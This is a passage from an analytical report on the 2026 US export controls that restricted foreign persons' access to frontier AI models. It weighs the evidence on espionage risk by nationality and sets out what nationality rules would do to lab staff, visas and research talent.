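| June 9–12 | General public | Small group of trusted partners | No licence needed |
| June 12–26 | None | None | Licence needed for both models |
| June 26–30 | None | Approved US organisations | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| From July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others | No licence needed |

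Anthropic made four public commitments when the controls ended. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a common safety standard for the industry. None of these requires Anthropic to screen its foreign staff or restrict their work. Neither Anthropic nor Commerce has disclosed any private request for such measures.

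### GPT-5.6 and the list of trusted partners

OpenAI accepted limits on its next model, although no export order to the company is publicly known. On June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did this at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown, and called it a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks. Axios reports that the company had also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

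Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early customers, but by mid-July, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent program, Daybreak, needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which cites CNBC. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to get on the list and an opaque selection process.

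Both accounts of whether the system is voluntary have some merit. The June 2 order doesn't require labs to take part, but Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's process. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days, another lab would find it hard to refuse to take part.

For foreign staff, a list of approved organisations is much better than a rule about individuals. A bank on the June 26 list could let its Indian and Chinese engineers use Mythos 5 without checking anyone's passport, because Commerce had exempted them. Anthropic also doesn't have to sort users by nationality, since it only needs to know which customer it is serving. But foreign companies can be left out entirely. Officials could also start asking about an applicant's foreign employees, and without published criteria,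 outsiders would have trouble finding out.

### Could it happen again?

BIS could send another lab a similar letter with as little notice as Anthropic had. Lutnick withdrew the controls on two named models but kept the power to impose them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, calls the outcome a truce. The House members asked whether Commerce had sent or intended to send equivalent letters to other developers. No other lab appears to have disclosed one, but such letters are private unless the company or someone in government reveals them.

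A general rule would give labs more warning. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define which capabilities concern it and put models with those capabilities in a temporary category of the export control list. Labs could then work out before a launch whether their foreign staff would need licences. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier model releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

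Anthropic wants legislation too, although it opposed the June order. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to how Commerce used its power, saying the order did not come from a transparent process with clear technical grounds. It has since called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

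As of December 2026, no general federal rule makes a lab employee's access to a model depend on nationality. The Remote Access Security Act would not impose such a condition by itself, but it would let BIS require licences for foreign users of a hosted model. That requirement could cover lab employees unless BIS included an exemption like the one of June 26.

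## How strong is the case that foreign staff are a security risk?

The security case for keeping most of a lab's staff away from its most valuable files is strong, but the case for using nationality to decide who gets access is much weaker. People born abroad are overrepresented among known spies in the United States, so nationality is some evidence of risk. But very few foreign staff are spies, and a rule on foreign persons doesn't cover naturalised citizens who have the same family ties abroad. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, left evidence that would have looked suspicious whatever his nationality.

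### The case for restriction

Someone who copies a model's weights gets a working model without doing the years of research behind it, and the lab can't take the copy back. Training methods are also worth stealing, and a researcher can leave the lab with them memorized. Knowing which of fifty approaches worked could save a competitor months.

Some governments also have leverage over their citizens that the US can't remove. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Officials can also pressure relatives at home. An engineer with no wish to spy might give in, and the lab couldn't have predicted it from the engineer's record.

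The US already restricts access to its secrets by citizenship, since only citizens can ordinarily hold a security clearance. If model weights matter as much to national security as classified weapons data, supporters of restriction can fairly ask why the weights should get less protection.

In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, argued that the company's foreign workforce, including employees from China, added to the security risk because of China's intelligence law. He made the argument in a declaration filed in Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

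This point seems to have played little part in the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's entire rationale for the designation. He wrote mainly about Anthropic's contract demands, its possible control over models in military use, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, and it still relied on only one factor unique to the company, "trust".

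The judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning would apply equally if every Anthropic employee were American.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the Pentagon's security agency had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. So officials thought the company could protect classified work, but that doesn't mean they had approved its foreign engineers, who ordinarily couldn't do that work.

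### Ding's theft and two unproven cases

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese technology company that offered him the job of chief technology officer. He also founded a second Chinese technology company, to train large AI models, while he was still at Google. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left.

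In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

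Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's seven economic espionage convictions on August 20. Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires a link to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The judge found that the trial evidence had not tied the people Ding worked with in China to the Chinese state (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

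On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count had carried a maximum of ten years (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

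Ding's case supports part of the argument for restriction. He was a Chinese engineer at Google who took valuable AI secrets for use in China, and Google lost them whether they went to a ministry or a startup. But the case is poor evidence that Chinese staff are compelled to steal, because Ding was building his own business and applied for a Chinese government talent programme himself. He also took designs for computing infrastructure rather than model weights. A rule on foreign persons would not necessarily have covered him, because US export law doesn't treat green card holders as foreign persons.

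The other two cases are unproven. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. This is a civil claim, and the company that stood to gain is American. A lab can lose a great deal to a domestic competitor, but barring foreign nationals is meant to prevent theft that benefits other countries.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on suspicion of planting a recording device (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, 2026). *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer had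 no authority to attend meetings there, and security staff later found another similar recorder in his bag.

According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials say the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. The arrested engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Even if prosecutors prove the allegations, it will matter who wanted the recordings, since a competitor, an investor or a government could benefit from them. A rule on who may use a model also wouldn't control who can enter a conference room.

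Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate. They also leave out any thief who wasn't caught and any incident that a lab settled quietly to avoid publicity.

### Who gets caught spying?

Nowrasteh (2021) made the largest count of spies by birthplace in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil for states or businesses between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (60 percent) were born abroad, 583 were born in the US, and the origins of 12 were unknown. That is about 1 spy a year per 2.2 million foreign-born residents and 1 per 13.1 million native-born Americans, a sixfold difference.

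This is the best statistical evidence for restrictions, and it comes from an institute that favours immigration and has little reason to exaggerate the risk. But the count is by birthplace, so it includes naturalised citizens, whom a nationality rule wouldn't cover. Businesses were the victims in only about one case in six.

The rates also cover the whole population, but a lab needs the rate among engineers with access to secrets. Immigrants are more likely than other Americans to work in science and technology, which would produce part of the gap even if engineers of every origin stole secrets at the same rate.

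Another problem is that Nowrasteh could count only the spies whom the authorities identified. If investigators are twice as likely to catch a foreign-born spy as a native-born one because they watch immigrants more closely, the true gap is threefold rather than sixfold. The gap could also be larger than sixfold if foreign intelligence services train their agents well enough to escape notice.

*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018) found some evidence of closer scrutiny. Kim sampled 136 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act up to 2015 and inferred the defendants' ethnicity from their names. The share of defendants with Chinese heritage rose from 17 percent before 2009 to 52 percent afterwards. About one in five of the Asian defendants were never proven guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants.

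More theft on behalf of China could explain the rise in prosecutions, but not why so many of the cases failed. The failures suggest that prosecutors were charging Asian defendants on weaker evidence. The sample is small, though, and a defendant's citizenship can't be inferred from their name.

### The China Initiative's record

The Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022, with economic espionage as a main target. The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built a database from its announcements and court records. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), they reported 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants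 had been convicted by then.

The conviction figure makes the initiative look worse than it was, because some defendants were in China, where US courts couldn't reach them, and other cases were still open. The initiative also caught real spies. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. Xu had cultivated one of the company's engineers, an approach that labs have reason to fear.

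The cases against academics were much weaker, and they frightened many scientists who were never charged. Most were about undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. The first to reach trial was against Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the US. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA about his research grants.

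Hu's case shows that investigators can wrongly accuse someone when they start with the person's links to a country and then look for an offence. A lab that treats every Chinese employee as a suspect would run the same risk, with less evidence than the FBI had and no judge to correct its mistakes.

### An invented lab with three spies

Spies are so rare that a rule can remove most of them even though almost everyone it affects is innocent. Imagine a lab with a staff of 2,000 foreign persons and 3,000 US persons. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the foreign persons is a spy, compared with 1 in 3,000 of the US persons. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real rates.

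The lab then has three expected spies: one US person and two foreign persons. Excluding every foreign person removes two of the three, along with 1,998 innocent people. The table varies the rate for foreign persons and keeps everything else the same.

| Spies among foreign persons | Expected foreign spies | Share of all expected spies removed | Innocent people excluded per spy |
|---|---|---|---|
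| 1 in 3,000 | 0.67 | 40% | 2,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 67% | 999 |
| 1 in 500 | 4 | 80% | 499 |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 91% | 199 |

In the second row of the table, foreign persons are three times as likely to be spies as US persons. In the third row they are six times as likely, which is the ratio Nowrasteh found when comparing people by birthplace. Even in the last row, where the lab has ten foreign spies, more than 99 percent of the people it excludes are not spies.

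Exclusion would still leave the lab with one expected spy among its US persons. With the original rates, it lowers the chance of having at least one spy from 95 percent to 63 percent, and a single spy is enough to copy the weights. A supporter of restriction could accept all this and still argue that losing access to a model is a limited harm to each innocent employee, while the theft of a dangerous model could harm millions of people. That argument would be good only if exclusion made theft unlikely, which these rates don't support.

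Now suppose the lab lets only 100 people access the weights and chooses them without regard to nationality, so that 60 are US persons and 40 are foreign persons.

| Who can reach the weights | Expected spies with access | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 3 | 95% |
| All 3,000 US persons | 1 | 63% |
| 100 people, mixed | 0.06 | 6% |
| 100 US persons | 0.03 | 3% |

Cutting the access list to 100 people reduces the risk far more than excluding foreigners does, and nobody has to leave the lab. Restricting those 100 places to US persons would roughly halve the remaining risk. That could be worthwhile for a few extremely sensitive jobs, if the lab could fill them without losing people it needed.

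The example assumes that spies are no more likely than anyone else to end up among the 100. But a spy would try to join the group, and a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit its members. If this made each member ten times as likely to be a spy, the mixed group would have a 45 percent chance of containing at least one. That is uncomfortably high, but still lower than the chance for 3,000 US persons.

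Short access lists work less well for training methods than for weights, because hundreds of researchers may need to know the methods for their work. Excluding foreign persons would protect the methods better than it protects weights, but it would also harm the lab more, because many of the people who develop the methods would be excluded.

### Citizens and hackers

US citizens have also spied for foreign governments. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both born in the US and vetted for years, sold secrets to Moscow. In January 2026 a judge sentenced Jinchao Wei, a former US Navy sailor, to 200 months in prison for selling ship manuals to a Chinese intelligence officer, according to The Independent (2026). Wei was born in China and had become a US citizen. *Former US Navy sailor sentenced in San Diego for Chinese espionage* (General, 2026) reports that the jury acquitted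 him of naturalisation fraud.

If a lab barred foreign persons, an intelligence service would presumably try harder to recruit citizens, and the rule would then remove fewer than two of the invented lab's three spies. Supporters can reply that citizens are harder to recruit because a foreign government usually has less leverage over them. That is probably true on average, but Wei, a citizen, received little more than $12,000.

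Hackers can also steal the weights remotely, which makes excluding foreign persons less useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each spy in the lab has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and that outside hackers have a 20 percent chance. Exclusion then lowers the total risk of theft from about 41 percent to 28 percent. If the hackers' chance is 60 percent, exclusion only lowers the risk from 70 percent to 64 percent.

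Insiders still matter because they become more valuable to foreign governments as labs get better at keeping hackers out, and because they can help hackers get in. But a lab with poor computer security would gain more from fixing that than from screening staff by nationality. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without an insider, through distillation. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale.

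### What nationality adds

Once a lab knows about an employee's conduct, nationality adds fairly little to its assessment of the risk. Suppose that half of all spies copy large numbers of confidential files to a private account, and that 1 in 1,000 innocent employees does the same by mistake. At the invented lab's original rates of spying, a US person who does this has about a 14 percent chance of being a spy, and a foreign person has a 33 percent chance. The foreign person is more likely to be a spy, but both chances are high enough that the lab should investigate immediately.

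Foreign contacts are weaker evidence of risk than copied files or undisclosed outside work, because innocent people from abroad have so many such contacts. Weekly calls to China mean very little if an employee's parents live there. An undisclosed job with a Chinese AI company is much stronger evidence, whatever the employee's nationality. Ding had copied files and also had an outside business.

The best reply from supporters of restrictions is that suspicious conduct can appear too late for a lab to prevent a theft. Ding had been uploading files for a year before he stopped, and a thief with access to the weights might need only an afternoon. An employee whose family is threatened may also do nothing suspicious until the theft itself. In those cases a lab has to judge the risk beforehand, when it has little evidence besides the person's background.

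The most relevant part of a person's background is whether it gives a foreign government a way to put pressure on them, and immigration status is a poor guide to that. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai could face the same threats as a colleague on an H-1B, while a Canadian with no relatives in China is much less exposed. The June 2026 directive would have barred the Canadian but not the naturalised American.

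## What would a nationality rule do inside a lab?

A rule that kept foreign persons away from a lab's newest model would most harm the foreign staff who build and test that model, because they can't do that work on any other model. Other foreign engineers could use an older model, so they would work more slowly but keep their jobs. The total harm would depend largely on how narrowly the government wrote the rule.

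### The model as a work tool

Anthropic's engineers now write little code by hand. According to the company's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, a figure reported in the French technology site LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). People still decide what to build and check the results, so the figure doesn't mean Claude does 90 percent of the job. But an engineer who had to write everything by hand again would get far less done than colleagues who could use Claude.

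An access rule on one or two models wouldn't go that far. Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June 2026. An engineer who lost Fable 5 could keep working with a somewhat weaker assistant, and for routine code the difference may have been small. The difference would grow if the government applied the same rule to every new model, because foreign staff would fall another generation behind with each release.

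People who work on the newest model can't fall back on an older one. Tests of Opus 4.8 can't show whether Fable 5 would help someone build a weapon. 新智元 points out that training, safety evaluation, attempts to break the model and the systems that run it all depend on one another. When a model misbehaves, the cause may be its training data, its later fine-tuning or the instructions a product gives it, and people from several teams have to examine the model together to find the cause. Andrej Karpathy may well have a green card, but that wouldn't exempt any visa holders on the team he leads.

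### What the lab would have to wall off

Blocking an employee's login to a model is easier than closing the other routes to it. A tool or agent may also call the model under another name, as Greenberg Traurig warned, or switch to it automatically when its first-choice model isn't available. An outside supplier may keep sending the model requests. The lab would have to find all these routes, cut them off for some employees and not others, and record when it did so.

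A rule on access to a model doesn't automatically cover the model's output, and ordinary code needs no licence. Foreign engineers could therefore still work on ordinary shared code, even though nearly every file they open may contain something Claude wrote. The lab would have to restrict access to code that reveals unpublished training methods only if the rule covered those methods too.

Chat channels and logs are harder to separate. Engineers paste a model's answers into a channel to ask colleagues what went wrong, and evaluation logs record the answers in full. Reading a pasted answer probably isn't the same as using the model, though the answer could contain controlled information. If a channel includes a bot that runs on the restricted model, a foreign employee who asks the bot a question is using the model directly, so the lab would have to remove the bot or split the channel by immigration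 status.

AI agents make the boundary even harder to draw. Suppose a US citizen asks an agent to find out why a training run failed, and the agent messages a Canadian colleague for a missing detail. The agent acts on the reply, and the two exchange messages for an hour. No official guidance appears to settle whether the Canadian has used the model. A cautious lab would stop its agents from contacting foreign persons, which would cut those employees out of a growing share of everyday work.

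### Four ways to write the rule

A hypothetical lab with assumed numbers makes the effects of different rules easier to compare. The lab has 1,000 researchers in the United States, working in 125 teams of eight. Three hundred are foreign persons, in line with the rough guess of 30 percent for Anthropic, and half of those are nationals of countries, such as China, that are on a government list. Fifty of the 1,000 can copy the weights or run the most dangerous evaluations, and 15 of the 50 are foreign persons.

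| Rule | Researchers it restricts | Teams with a restricted member | What the lab must wall off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar all foreign persons from a model | 300 | About 118 of 125 | The model and every tool, channel and agent that reaches it |
| Bar only nationals of listed countries | 150 | About 91 of 125 | The same systems, from fewer people |
| Limit only weights and the most dangerous evaluations | 15 | About 14 of 125 | Stored weights, and the questions, answers and logs of those evaluations |
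| Require an individual licence for the model | 300 at first, fewer as licences arrive | About 118 of 125 at first | The same systems as a full bar, from anyone without a licence |

The team counts assume that foreign persons are spread randomly across teams. The chance that a team of eight has none is then 0.7^8, or about 6 percent. In a real lab, foreign persons would probably cluster in certain teams, so the rule would disrupt fewer teams but might remove most members of some.

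**Barring all foreign persons** would leave the lab with 700 researchers who could work on its newest model. Safety testing would suffer quickly because much of it happens in the weeks before a release. If 30 of 100 testers had to stop, a four-week test would take the other 70 nearly six weeks, so the lab would have to delay the release or test less. Security teams would lose people who investigate misuse of the model while also having to build and maintain complicated new access controls.

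Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that an industry-wide version of the June order would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. The claim about legality goes too far, since US persons could continue the work without a licence. The claim about profit is plausible if the labs also lose their foreign customers, but losing foreign staff alone probably wouldn't make the models unprofitable. Rahman reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion. It could afford to pay much more for scarce American researchers, though finding them would be harder.

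**Barring only listed nationalities** would exempt the British and Canadian staff. In the example, this halves the number of people restricted but reduces the number of disrupted teams by less than a quarter, and the lab still has to build all the same access barriers. If China is on the list, the rule would also restrict the people who wait longest for a green card, and the lab would have to rely on Chinese speakers who are naturalised citizens or permanent residents to test whether a model's safeguards work in Chinese.

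**Limiting only the weights and the most dangerous evaluations** would be far less disruptive. Most researchers never need a copy of the weights, and the lab could keep its ordinary tools, channels and agents open to everyone. But if two of those 15 people were the lab's only specialists in a particular class of pathogen, the remaining testers might miss something the specialists would have recognised. The rule would also do little to protect training methods.

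**Requiring individual licences** would mean that a growing lab always had employees waiting for approval. If the lab hires 400 researchers a year, 120 of them foreign persons, and each licence takes three months, about 30 new employees are waiting at any time. A licence tied to one named model may also arrive too late to be useful. Anthropic launched Mythos in early April 2026, according to Albergotti, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months later. The government could avoid this problem by licensing a person for a project or a family of models.

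Licences would work much better with the narrow rule, since the lab would then need 15 rather than 300. Just Security similarly argues that the burden of licensing is tolerable when it falls on a small set of roles. Licences for Chinese nationals might still be refused.

### London and other offices abroad

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there too. Most of their staff there are foreign persons under US law, and many have never worked in the United States. Under a nationality rule, a Londoner who joined DeepMind before Google bought it could need permission from the US Commerce Department to keep doing the same job.

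The June order was even broader, and on a strict reading it also covered Americans in Anthropic's London office. There seems to be no public account of its effect on that office. The best-documented case abroad involves a customer. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, the legal AI company that sued the government, had software developers in Canada who lost access.

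SC Media UK also says that Fable 5 returned after a "nationality-verification regime" was introduced. This is probably a mistake, because Commerce withdrew the licence requirement altogether, which would have left such a system with nothing to enforce, and Anthropic's public commitments didn't include one.

Staff abroad can't solve the problem by waiting for a green card, as some of their colleagues in San Francisco can, unless they are willing to move to the United States. If the lab has no other work for them, they face redundancy, but they don't risk losing the right to live where they live.

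Licensing a foreign office could be simpler than licensing foreign staff in California. Each deemed-export application covers one person, while an ordinary export licence can name a company or office as the recipient. The Export Administration Regulations let that office share the technology with its regular employees under certain conditions, which can include screening people of some nationalities. One licence for a London office might therefore cover several hundred people, though BIS could refuse it or attach tighter conditions.

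DeepMind's London staff lead much of Google's frontier research, so a full bar would split the lab in two. Google could move the newest models to an all-American team, but many of the people who know most about those models could then no longer work on them. Or it could train more models in Britain. A rule meant to keep AI technology in the United States could therefore give Google a reason to develop more of it abroad. US rules might still cover a model that British staff trained in a British data centre, depending on how much controlled American technology went into it, and BIS could widen that coverage, as its 2025 rule on weights did for some foreign-made models.

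Security teams also use foreign offices to cover the night. When it is 9 a.m. in London, it is 1 a.m. in San Francisco, so a British engineer can deal with a break-in while American colleagues are asleep. If that engineer can't access the affected model, the team has to wake someone in California, which gives the intruder more time.

### Reassigned, idle or dismissed

If a new rule barred an engineer on an H-1B visa from the model she works on, her lab could give her other work, pay her to wait, or dismiss her.

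Moving to other work is the best of these options for most people, but an employee's visa limits what the lab can offer her. An H-1B petition covers a particular job, and the employer has to file an amended petition if that job changes substantially. The lab probably wouldn't need to amend the petition to move her from training models to building products with an older model, as long as she stayed in the same occupation and city. It would need to amend it to move her into sales, and a sales job might not qualify for an H-1B at all. A graduate on OPT needs work related to their degree, and if they are on the 24-month extension, their employer must also update the training plan after a significant change.

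Under federal wage rules, a lab must keep paying an H-1B worker her required salary when she is idle because of the lab's decision, a lack of work, or the lack of a permit or licence. The last category would probably include a missing export licence. The duty to pay ends only with a genuine dismissal, in which the lab notifies USCIS and offers to pay for her trip home.

A frontier lab could easily afford to pay staff while they wait. At xAI's median base salary of $275,000, paying 30 people for a full year would cost about $8 million. Staff on O-1 visas or OPT don't have the same wage guarantee, so they depend more on their contracts and the lab's goodwill. A long wait is bad for anyone's career in this field, because work from six months ago is already dated.

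A reassignment doesn't have to end a green card case. The PERM certification is for a specific future job, so the lab can continue the case if it still genuinely intends to give the employee that job when the card arrives. Under a rule on foreign persons, she can't do the job now but could do it on the day she becomes a permanent resident. The risk is greater if the lab reorganises permanently and her old job disappears, because the lab may then have to start PERM again for a different job.

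Dismissal is much more dangerous, and the danger depends on her place in the green card queue. If she has already filed her own green card application, she can generally stay in the country while it is pending. Many people born in India and China wait years before they can file. While they wait, they may have an approved petition from their employer and have lived in the United States for a decade, but they have no independent right to remain when the job ends.

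### The 60-day grace period

A 60-day grace period, introduced in January 2017, gives these workers time to find another job, but it ends early if their authorised stay runs out first. Shen (2026) explains in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, that a worker gets only one such period for each authorised stay. The grace period doesn't give them permission to work, and DHS can shorten or refuse it in an individual case.

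On September 11, 2026, DHS proposed to abolish the grace period. Affected workers would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). De Guzman (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*, adds that the government would consider some of them immediately removable. The proposal also covers workers' families and the separate work visas for Canadians, Mexicans and Australians, according to Prokerala's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). People with another basis for staying, such as a pending green card application, would be less exposed.

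DHS wants to restore "a direct relationship" between a worker's status and the job that justified it, according to the official summary on NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). It also wants to reduce its workload. Since fiscal 2018, officials have had to assess eligibility for the grace period in more than 1.9 million petitions and applications, according to the law firm Manifest Law (2026). Before 2017, the firm says, a worker was generally out of status the day after the job ended.

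Shen replies that the 60-day grace period lets employers recruit people whom the government has already vetted, and makes it less likely that one job loss will separate a family. The Chamber represents employers, who benefit from a larger pool of candidates. But the argument is a good one for labs in particular, because sixty days is enough time for a strong researcher to interview and for a competitor to file a new petition. Without the grace period, the competitor would have to file before the last day of the researcher's old job.

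The proposal had drawn 31,383 comments when the comment period closed on November 10, according to Prokerala's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026). In September, Manifest Law expected the rule to take at least a few more months to become final. The current 60-day grace period applies until then.

The grace period would matter a great deal in a repeat of June 2026. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a visa holder dismissed on the first day could have been back at work before a third of the grace period had passed. Under the proposed rule, that person would have lost status almost at once. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic dismissed anyone, and a well-funded lab would be foolish to do so while it was still negotiating. A smaller company that couldn't afford to pay idle staff might have less choice.

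### What staff said in June 2026

No visa holder at Anthropic appears to have published an account of those 18 days. The closest record is a few internal messages that the New York Times saw and NDTV summarised. One employee asked colleagues, "What are you telling your clients?" Another wrote, "I don't understand what the issue is." Staff also discussed whether the order could disrupt the company's plans to go public.

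None of the quoted messages is about a visa, a green card or a lost project, and the report doesn't give the writers' nationalities. Foreign staff may have been less worried than outsiders assumed, or they may just as easily have avoided the subject on a company system, which would be sensible for someone whose right to live in the country depends on an employer in dispute with the government. There are also few messages, and customers had lost the models as well as employees, so it isn't surprising that people talked about customers.

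Accounts from elsewhere in the industry are second-hand. The State of AI says that foreign-born engineers at other companies were among the people most worried that weekend, but it quotes none of them. According to 新智元, the Financial Times reported that AI companies had spent several days working with the government to keep foreign researchers involved in building the most advanced models. Executives evidently took the threat seriously. It is unknown how many individual researchers did, or how many started looking for jobs abroad.

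### How far the defence comparison holds

Supporters of nationality rules can point to defence contractors, aerospace firms, chip makers and research universities, which have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades, according to Just Security. They still build advanced products such as jet engines, and many of them still employ foreign engineers. This is evidence against the claim that such a rule would make frontier research impossible.

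Labs could reorganise too, if they had time. With a year's notice, a lab could form a core team of US persons around its newest model and move everyone else to work on released models, products and research intended for publication. The core team would lose some talented people, but the lab wouldn't have to dismiss anyone. This would be even easier for a company that had hired with the rule in mind from the start.

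The comparison with missile drawings works well for model weights, which a company can keep in a few places and most employees never need to open. It works fairly well for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which a lab can run in a separate room with a separate team.

A nationality rule works badly for everyday use of the model. An aerospace engineer who is barred from seeing a radar design can still use the company's design software, search its files and email colleagues. At an AI lab, the restricted model may be the tool staff use for all of those tasks. Unlike a drawing, a model also produces new material whenever someone prompts it. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log the prompts and outputs of internal models, whereas other industries mainly log who opened which file.

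Defence companies usually know the rules before they hire people and start work. Fiona Phillips, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, told SC Media UK that controls on technologies such as semiconductors generally set out restrictions in advance, so that businesses can plan their contracts and compliance around them. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to do so. AI work also moves faster. A three-month wait for an engineer's licence makes little difference to a fighter jet that stays in production for decades, but a model can be its lab's best for less time than that.

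A defence contractor's main rivals for Pentagon work follow the same nationality rules, so none of them gains much from the others' delays. An industry-wide rule would likewise apply to all American labs, which is fairer than an order to a single company, but it would not slow down their competitors in China.

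## What do earlier restrictions show about lost talent?

Earlier US restrictions drove out few of the foreign scientists already in the country, but they discouraged a larger number from coming, and some who stayed produced less. No study has yet measured the effects of a nationality rule at an AI lab, and the June 2026 order lasted only 18 days. The closest evidence comes from the immigration quotas of the 1920s, shortages of H-1B visas, and US investigations of scientists with ties to China. In those cases, nearly everyone who already had a job could keep doing it. A full ban on foreign persons at AI labs would prevent them from doing much of their work, so more of them might leave.

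### People who never come

In 1921 and 1924 Congress sharply limited immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe, but it exempted students and professors. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, followed the careers of 82,094 American scientists and compared arrivals from these regions with arrivals from Northern and Western Europe. The two groups came in comparable numbers until 1924. After that, arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe declined while the other group kept growing. Moser and colleagues estimate that the US lost 1,164 scientists between 1925 and 1955, or about 38 a year.

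About 670 of them would have come as students, even though the law exempted students from the quotas. Young scientists may have taken the quotas as a sign that America didn't want them. The exemption covered only study, so a graduate who wanted a job in industry would presumably have faced the quota. A nationality rule at AI labs could put off students in the same way, because some students come hoping to work at one. But a short order on two models is a much weaker deterrent than the quotas, which lasted four decades and came with open hostility towards the people they kept out.

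Chinese students became less likely to choose the US after 2016, when relations between the two countries worsened. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to compare ethnically Chinese trainees in science and engineering with other trainees. By 2019 the Chinese group had become 15 percent less likely to start an American PhD and more likely to go to another English-speaking country. The change also appeared among ethnically Chinese students from outside China, so fear of hostility was probably part of the cause.

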